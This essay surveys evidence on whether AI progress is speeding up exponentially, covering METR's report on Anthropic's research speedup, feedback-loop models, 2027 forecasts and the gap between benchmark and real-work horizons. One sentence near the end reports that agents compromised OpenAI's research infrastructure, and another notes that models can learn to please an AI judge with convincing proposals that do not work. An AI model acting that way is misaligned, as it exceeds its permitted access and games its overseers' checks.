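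Anthropic's own account had been slightly more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the figure just below two and said the true speedup was plausibly higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

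Anthropic's interests could bias the result either way. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive had just urged the industry to slow down. Fast progress helps to sell shares, but progress that looks out of control may invite regulation. METR's access to internal data makes its report far better evidence than a company statement, but the report is still only one estimate for one company over one year.

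### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

To double the overall rate of progress, researchers' output has to more than double. In Cotra's example, computing power and algorithms each used to double once a year, giving two doublings of effective compute a year. Twice the progress would mean four doublings a year. If computing power still provides only one, algorithms have to provide three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. With other reasonable assumptions, and some allowance for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

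Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI must by now be multiplying researchers' work by about ten.

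Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which is close to 10, but the agreement may be partly luck because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

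*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test of whether help on this scale is enough to keep progress speeding up. Its estimates suggest that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The loop then sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 ECI points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, that is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% needed.

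The newer figure of 12 changes the result somewhat. It means a rise from fourfold to twelvefold in about seven months. The public trend would add about eight ECI points in that time, so the rise is about 14% a point, which is close to the threshold if taken at face value. But if researchers' labour counts for only half of research effort, as in Cotra's calculation, both percentages halve. The self-reports therefore suggest that the loop is getting stronger but may still be too weak to sustain itself.

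### Three stages of the loop

Some of the excitement about METR's report comes from treating two conclusions as one, which Davidson (2026) separates in *Updates from METR report*. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He considers this clear, because AI is already better at research than he realised and is improving faster. The second is that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, even on a fixed amount of computing power. He finds the evidence for this much weaker, and he breaks the feedback loop into its parts to show why.

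The loop starts when a more able model provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ECI produced a large rise in useful labour. That labour then has to increase total research effort, even though experiments need chips. He changed his mind only a little about this second link, because a doubling of progress shows that experiments haven't blocked the loop so far, but they still could. Finally, more effort has to produce more able models. He thinks this link is also slightly stronger than it seemed, because some of the recent speedup came without extra effort, when reinforcement learning turned out to work well.

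Davidson notes that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it some other way. If the pace of progress doubled without much help from AI, then ordinary research effort must have been unusually productive, which would also strengthen any future feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

He concludes that it "could go either way", but he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without any lasting acceleration. In the model, that speedup corresponds to a large rise in R, while lasting acceleration requires λ to exceed β. METR's report is good evidence of the rise in R but much weaker evidence about the exponents.

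### A forecast for 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

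The analysis starts from METR's figures. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The analysis then applies several methods.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 | Automation adds no further speed |
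| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and the growth is exponential |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Automation adds no further speed |
| Extend the extra help gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | The help per point keeps rising steadily |
| Toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 | The software loop sustains itself |
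| The group's older model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The older model has the right structure |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Several of them use Anthropic's internal figures or METR's estimate, so an error in those would move many of the dates together. The methods also assume that a trend only one or two years old will continue.

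The earliest date is the least reliable. Even the most aggressive version of the group's older model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match this speedup produces a forecast, but such an unexpected result is also a sign that something in the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

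Several of the simple methods leave out any further speedup from automation, which could make their dates too late if AI has already doubled the rate of progress. A forecast of full automation in 2027 therefore doesn't depend on faster-than-exponential growth, although a forecast of what happens afterwards does.

### Will experiments run short of computing power?

The main argument against a lasting acceleration is that AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. Suppose again that labour and experiments matter equally, and that computing power for experiments is fixed. Research effort then rises only with the square root of A, which in effect cuts λ from 0.6 to 0.3. That is below β even when β is 0.5, so progress slows down instead of speeding up, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the last.

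Forethought replies that better software also makes experiments need less computing power. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size, and research effort again rises in proportion to A. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But the reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the newest models, because the same chips then can't run more of them than before.

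Past data haven't settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in research. The two versions of its model give different answers.

The 2026 evidence counts against the strongest form of this argument, which holds that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power speeds up too. Progress sped up even though computing power didn't. If AI has made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that at most roughly 40% of the original research time can have been spent on waiting that AI can't shorten.

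A milder form of the argument still holds. If extra labour can't speed up 20% of the research, ten times as much labour makes research 3.6 times as fast, but a hundred times as much makes it only 4.8 times as fast, and no amount can make it more than five times as fast. A company's research could therefore speed up sharply one year and hardly at all the next. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, which is evidence against an early ceiling. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

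AIs that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can grow 100-fold again only if it is still below 1%. Once AI labour uses a large part of the chips, adding more of it leaves fewer chips for experiments.

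Some algorithms work only at large scale. In an extreme case from the same paper, ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A measures algorithmic progress and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 makes the model 100 times as able, and raising it further does nothing. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so we can't infer from the doubling of progress how the loop would perform without that growth.

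### Is AI research too messy to automate?

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critique of earlier forecasts of an intelligence explosion, argues that AI is suited to the parts of research whose results a computer can score, such as making chips run closer to their maximum speed. But the ideas behind GPT-3 and the first reasoning models came from intuition, long study of the data and gambles on large training runs. Some useful discoveries are luck. Researchers building a model called Tülu 3 found that training it on a small set of instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics. The essay predicts a lot of progress from AI, but no "obvious acceleration".

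METR's estimate is strong evidence against that last prediction, at least at Anthropic. AI also shows signs of acquiring some of the judgement that, according to the essay, it lacked. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time.

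But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where the essay expected AI to do well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at mathematics, programming and its own algorithms while messier abilities improve at the old pace. It also describes "growth spurts" that end when AI has improved everything it knows how to improve. For instance, if half of the computation in training comes from steps that AI can make more efficient, removing that half would only double overall efficiency. And if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's computing power, perfecting it could at most double its speed.

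Ordinary diminishing returns are harder to judge because they act slowly. At Anthropic's new pace, effective compute might double four times in a year. In the model, with λ at 0.6, four doublings of A would raise the growth rate by 32% if β were 0.5 and lower it by 24% if β were 0.7. If progress started at twice the historical rate, it would end up at 2.6 times the historical rate in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. Both figures lie within METR's confidence interval for the present rate, so another year of equally uncertain measurements might not show whether the loop is speeding up or slowing down.

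## Do gains on tests show up in real work?

METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks too. Real work is often messier. Instructions may be vague, the goal may change halfway through, and it can take months to find out whether a result was any good. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how its agents perform on such work, based on the tasks its own researchers give them.

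### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
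| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explained an earlier version of the method in September. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the work that is hard to judge, so even this record of real work may over-represent tasks with a clear result. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, but the times are still estimates, whereas METR times people doing its tasks.

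Agents do better with human help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction and the 35% includes only work done alone.

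The researchers find the agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a substantial gain, though far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, and both numbers come from people's impressions.

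Use of the agents has grown even faster than their success rates. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. But this measures how much work people give to agents, and part of the rise may come from switching to more expensive models.

### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and never improve. If 5% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the easy share rises to 43%, the success rate doubles to about 46%.

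The September report contains a hint of such a shift. Researchers' use of agents to monitor training runs grew notably between January and August, and agents later succeeded at this work 79% of the time. If many of these tasks take two to four hours, they would have raised the average for that band.

The bias can also go the other way, because people tend to try harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. Suppose half of the delegated tasks are easy at first, and the overall success rate is 50%. The agents then improve to 95% on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones, but researchers respond by delegating nine hard tasks for every easy one. The overall success rate is still 50%, so the chart shows no improvement.

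Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that people outside OpenAI are becoming more ambitious in this way. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's time bands remove part of this effect by comparing tasks of similar length, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

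### How Naam gets a 33-fold gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the new data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares two 80% horizons for each company. One is projected from tests by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR time horizon. The other comes from records of work inside the company. The projected horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which published its figures with a model called Gemini 4 Argon.

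Naam also compares the internal horizons with a projection from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The table uses these figures to calculate the other projections, assuming that Naam used the same internal horizons throughout.

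| Projection | 80% horizon | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI score of the company's own model | 6.6 hours (OpenAI), 6.2 hours (Google) | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 22 hours (OpenAI), 17 hours (Google) | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the best model | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The twelve-minute figure is compatible with agents completing almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks. If METR's curve passes through OpenAI's October success rates at the middle of each time band, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The curve is unusually flat, with a β of 0.66, so agents fail a fair number of short tasks but still complete a third of the long ones.

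The gap would be a third to a half as large at a 50% success rate. In METR's first study, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. By that ratio, the 50% horizon projected from the tests would be about 26 to 40 hours for OpenAI's model, which is 12 to 18 times the 2.2 hours. Either success rate is reasonable, but 80% is closer to what most employers need.

Some of the gap may come from measuring task length against different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, a one-hour task at OpenAI could be a 5-to-18-hour task on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about two- to sevenfold. But METR's comparison covered only a few tasks, and OpenAI's estimates may not assume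 such an experienced person.

### The ECI, Anthropic's lead and impossible tasks

Naam lists three objections to his own argument, one of which is that the ECI may not be the best measure to start from. A small change in how ECI points are converted to hours can halve the ratio between two models' horizons. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, a difference of 19 points. If the horizon doubles every four points, Astra's is 27 times as long as o3's, but if it doubles every five, Astra's is only 14 times as long. Still, the projection would have to be wrong by five doublings to remove a 33-fold gap, which seems too much to blame on the conversion alone.

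Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper problem that every measure of AI tracks something related to ability rather than ability itself. This supports Naam's case as much as it counts against it, because if ECI points don't translate reliably into useful work, forecasts that extend ECI scores into the future have the same weakness.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's internal results with the best model from anyone. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's results with projections for its own model.

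Anthropic could still be better at turning test scores into real work. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI measures success without intervention, so we can't compare the two companies' figures directly. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing too little, and the redactions in METR's assessment leave outsiders with few other figures.

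The last objection is that nobody could have done some of the tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make a wrong idea work. METR's tasks are seldom impossible, since people have completed most of them. Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a share q of tasks is impossible, and success on the rest follows METR's curve with a β of 1 and a 50% horizon of h. The overall 80% horizon is then h × (0.2 − q)/0.8, and the overall 50% horizon is h × (0.5 − q)/0.5.

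| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 × h | h |
| 10% | 0.125 × h | 0.8 × h |
| 15% | 0.063 × h | 0.7 × h |
| 20% | zero | 0.6 × h |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon loses three quarters of its length, while the 50% horizon loses less than a third. This could account for a good part of Naam's gap. But a constant share of impossible tasks can't explain why the gap would widen, because both horizons would still grow in proportion to h. The share would have to rise, perhaps because researchers are trying more ambitious ideas.

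So the 33-fold figure probably overstates the gap, but there is good reason to believe it is still large. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

### Tests of judgement

In the update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tested work that depends more on judgement than on getting a program to run. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. But Newsroom America also quotes METR as grading newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

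A design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use, so these two results are consistent. The grades are more informative about the trend, because a count of useful designs stays at zero until the models are good enough to produce one, however much they improve in the meantime. The models have improved within a year, but two grades aren't enough to show whether the improvement was exponential.

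In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The models' scores can be compared with human ratings, but a computer can't confirm those ratings by running a program.

Earlier tests found a similar contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" its predecessor on verifiable tasks, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

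The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI interviewed its own researchers, who had similar complaints about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights about the first stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that agents are starting to contribute ideas as well as code.

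### Why checkable work improves faster

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score each attempt. In programming, this takes only seconds. Recognising a well-designed evaluation is much harder than checking code. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each design, they can score 16 in a working day, and a million would take about 250 working years. Even an expert may have to wait months to see whether a new research direction succeeds.

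Developers can use another AI model as the judge, which is far cheaper. But training then rewards whatever the judge rates highly, so a model may learn to write proposals that sound convincing rather than ones that work. The method depends on the judge being able to tell the difference, and models lack that judgement.

Being able to check work also helps after training. An agent that writes software can run it, see the error and try again, but an agent that picks the wrong research question may get no sign of its mistake.

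Benchmarks favour the same kind of work, because their designers need answers they can score quickly and consistently. Epoch AI, which found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to verify. The charts may therefore overrepresent the work that is improving fastest.

Uneven progress across kinds of work is a problem for any single curve of "AI ability". Suppose the horizon for checkable work doubles every four months and the horizon for other work doubles every twelve, and both start at one hour. After two years they are 64 hours and four hours. An index that weights the two equally on a logarithmic scale shows 16 hours and a doubling time of six months. If three quarters of its weight is on checkable work, it shows 32 hours and a doubling time of 4.8 months. The index's pace depends on how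 many tests of each kind its designers happened to include, and it doesn't match the pace of either kind of work.

Many jobs also need both abilities in sequence. In the example, an agent could write a 30-hour program but would probably get stuck if it first had to spend 10 hours working out which program was worth writing.

Skill at checkable work may still carry over to work that is hard to check. A model that gets better at debugging may also get better at spotting flaws in an experiment. The improved grades for evaluation design fit this view, but training on more open-ended work could also explain them.

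### A constant lag or slower growth?

A gap between tests and real work could mean a constant delay or a growing one. If the test horizon is always 33 times the real one, both double equally fast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be about 18 months behind the tests. But real-world ability may grow more slowly, and then the delay would get longer every year.

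The next table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI and assumes that test horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The last column assumes that horizons on real work take twice as long to double.

| Years | Projected from tests | Real work with a constant lag | Real work with slower growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 67 hours | 2 hours | 38 minutes |
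| 2 | 670 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 | 6,800 hours | 200 hours | 6.4 hours |

After three years, the ratio is still 33 in one case and more than 1,000 in the other. Growth is exponential in every column, so real-world ability may still be growing exponentially even if Naam is right that it is growing more slowly.

Naam believes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. The published success rates for March and October allow a rough check. Putting METR's curve through the two time bands in each month gives these horizons:

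| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

When agents are required to succeed 80% of the time, their progress on real work quickly falls behind their progress on tests, as Naam says. But the length of real tasks they can complete with 50% success takes only a little longer to double than METR's 3.6 months. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

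But the 80% figures are fragile, because they are extrapolated from the slope between two time bands that both cover much longer tasks. If agents had completed 31% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes. A slightly worse result on long tasks would therefore double the estimate and cut the horizon's doubling time to about five months. Success rates for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would make the estimates much more reliable.

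Four months is also a short period, and this one was unusual. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments. These measures may have changed which models researchers used and which tasks they delegated, and so may partly explain the slow growth from June to October.

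A better test would keep the tasks fixed. OpenAI could take a random sample of the work that researchers delegated in March, including the vague and unsuccessful requests, and give it to each new model. Experts could judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and people could attempt some of the same tasks to show how many can be done. Changes in what researchers delegate would then no longer affect the results, but the test would be expensive and the tasks would gradually go out of date. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

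## Why is an exponential story easy to tell and hard to support?

Trends in real work are hard to establish, so people who call AI progress exponential usually rely on charts of test results or on the idea that AI will improve itself. Critics say both make a good story but are weak evidence. It is easy to find some measure that grew exponentially, to present a ratio as "times more capable", or to describe a feedback loop without asking what would slow it down. The people who tell the story may also gain from it. These criticisms are often fair when applied to particular claims, but they don't show that AI progress follows some other pattern.

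### Finding a measure that fits

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), used the word "exponentialism" for the belief that whatever has doubled regularly will keep doubling. Storage on the iPod, Apple's music player, shows how that belief can fail. Brooks had noted in his 2004 MIT Technology Review column, *The Other Exponentials*, that $400 bought a 10-gigabyte iPod in 2003 and a 20-gigabyte one in early 2004. If storage had kept doubling every year, the same price would have bought about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the largest iPhone had 256. Customers had little reason to pay for more storage once a player could hold almost anyone's music collection.

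Anyone looking for exponential growth can also choose among many measures. Suppose an analyst looks at 20, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of looking exponential by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and readers who see only that one can't tell how many the analyst discarded. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a chart of doubling times for "selected AI metrics that exhibit exponential growth". The chart is useful for comparing those measures, but it can't show that AI progress in general is exponential, because it excludes measures that grew in other ways.

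Even a single study can produce very different growth rates. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 104 days if they used only models from 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, the doubling time was about 70 days. Over two years, the seven-month rate gives 11-fold growth and the 70-day rate almost 1,400-fold. Kwa and colleagues thought the 70-day figure was too short because SWE-bench's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made early models look weaker than they were.

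A curve can also fit the data well when the data don't measure what readers think they do. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic checks, for poor code quality or broken conventions.

Researchers accused of picking a convenient measure can respond by testing it on data that played no part in the choice. Kwa and colleagues first found a trend among models from 2023 and 2024, then wrote a set of very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and its successors. The older models fell close to where the trend implied. METR published its chart in March 2025, before companies had released most of the models that now make up its steepest part, so those models provide another fair test. They have kept to at least exponential growth, but the doubling time is now about half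 the original one.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend held only for unusually tidy tasks. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to react to other people in real time. Among tasks under an hour, success rates in both the tidier and the messier half rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. But the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result therefore supports the trend for mildly messy work but provides little evidence about messier work.

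A different set of tasks might still give a different doubling time. METR called its trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition" in January 2026, when it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but that reanalysis varied the human times and kept METR's tasks, so it didn't test the effect of choosing different ones.

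### "5,000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues start from METR's seven-month doubling time, which gives growth of more than 200% a year. They take this to mean that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year", and more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. They project that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

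The numbers come from METR's 80% time horizons. tdo recorded GPT-5's as 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. "5,000 times more capable" therefore means that AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people about two working weeks. That would be a large advance, but few readers would guess this meaning from the phrase.

The two ratios also imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. In the same paper, O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that tests models on ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% on it and GPT-5 scored 57%, which would make GPT-5 about twice as capable. Ability has no natural unit, so neither 25 nor two is the true ratio, and a writer can choose whichever sounds better.

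The projection also treats every doubling as an equal gain. If GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, it grew from about 1 minute to 25. Most of that increase falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may therefore have been easier than later 25-fold increases.

But the forecast is quite reasonable without the word "capable", which exaggerates what the trend means. Lengthening GPT-5's horizon 200-fold takes 7.6 doublings. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over two years, until around the end of 2027, so a forecast of 2030 may even be too cautious. O'Neill and colleagues also warn that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

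### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, makes a more basic objection to phrases like "5,000 times more capable". He argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and pocket calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. In Kelly's view, "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless, and new AI systems will think differently from people rather than better.

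Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was growing exponentially by any measure, and that only the resources going into AI were. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that each new level of AI takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so levels are added "linearly". Kelly called this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. In this exchange, Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of exponential technology, claimed exponential growth only for the inputs to AI.

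Kelly's two objections don't fit together well. If intelligence can't be measured on one scale, nobody can show whether it is doubling. Kelly nevertheless stated that AIs were not getting twice as smart even every ten years.

Separate abilities can also rise together. In Kwa and colleagues' tests, different models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. The correlation was still 0.40 after they allowed for task length. This is good evidence of a shared scale of difficulty within software work, but that scale may be of little use for measuring judgement or physical skill.

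Kelly compared minds to machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outdo any human body, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. Language models have weakened this comparison, because one model can now write programs, translate and answer questions about law. His argument about limits is weaker still. He asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, given that temperature, space and speed are all finite. But a finite limit can be far above the human level, just as the speed of light is tens of millions of times that of the fastest sprinter.

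### A feedback loop with nothing to slow it down

The story of AI that improves itself often leaves out possible constraints. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023) lists five: computing power, algorithms, training data, the slow growth of scientific knowledge, and the unpredictability of the world.

One argument is that sorting algorithms improved most at the start, between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, while later ones such as Timsort in 2002 were only slightly better. Hartmann supposes that developers had already used 10% of all books and the internet. If each equal improvement takes ten times as much data as the last, the other 90% is enough for just one more. Another argument is that even a mind 1,000 times smarter than ours couldn't predict a complex system such as the weather far ahead, because small disturbances grow quickly.

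Hartmann then argues that exponential growth requires there to be no constraints, "because one is enough" to stop it. This is correct about growth that lasts forever, but growth over five years requires only that developers find a way around any constraint that becomes severe in that time.

Two of the five constraints have proved less immediate than Hartmann expected. Hartmann's post cites a prediction that Moore's law would end by about 2025, but Epoch AI's figures show chip performance per dollar still growing by about 50% a year. In a reply to a reader, Hartmann cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out in 2024, but progress sped up that year as developers turned to reinforcement learning. The slowness of real-world experiments and the unpredictability of the world are harder to overcome, although unpredictability mainly limits what a very able AI could achieve rather than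 how able it could become.

Two readers of the post raised good objections. One thought the arguments might justify calling exponential takeoff "currently unsupported", but not a myth. Missing evidence is enough to show that a claim is unsupported, but showing that this one is false would take evidence that growth will stop, and roughly when. The other reader also expected growth to level off, but far above human level. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer has neither limit. Hartmann put the ceiling near a very intelligent person who knows everything that humans know, which would make sense if AI could learn only from human records. But models also learn from their own attempts at problems that a computer can check.

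Hartmann's criticism applies more to the popular story than to careful models of the feedback loop. Those models include a term for how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and some of them predict that the loop will fade. When someone describes the loop, a reader can usefully ask whether they have given that term a value and said where it came from.

### Who gains from the story?

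Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes a world that has gambled trillions of dollars on continued exponential growth. AI companies need investors to believe in that growth. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the field's name, which first appeared in a 1955 proposal for research money. She calls it a marketing term that lumps together unrelated programs, such as those that predict protein shapes, play chess or match photographs of faces. If she is right, a steep curve for language models can make quite different products seem to be improving just as fast.

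A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. People's past forecasts are a better guide to how far to trust them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

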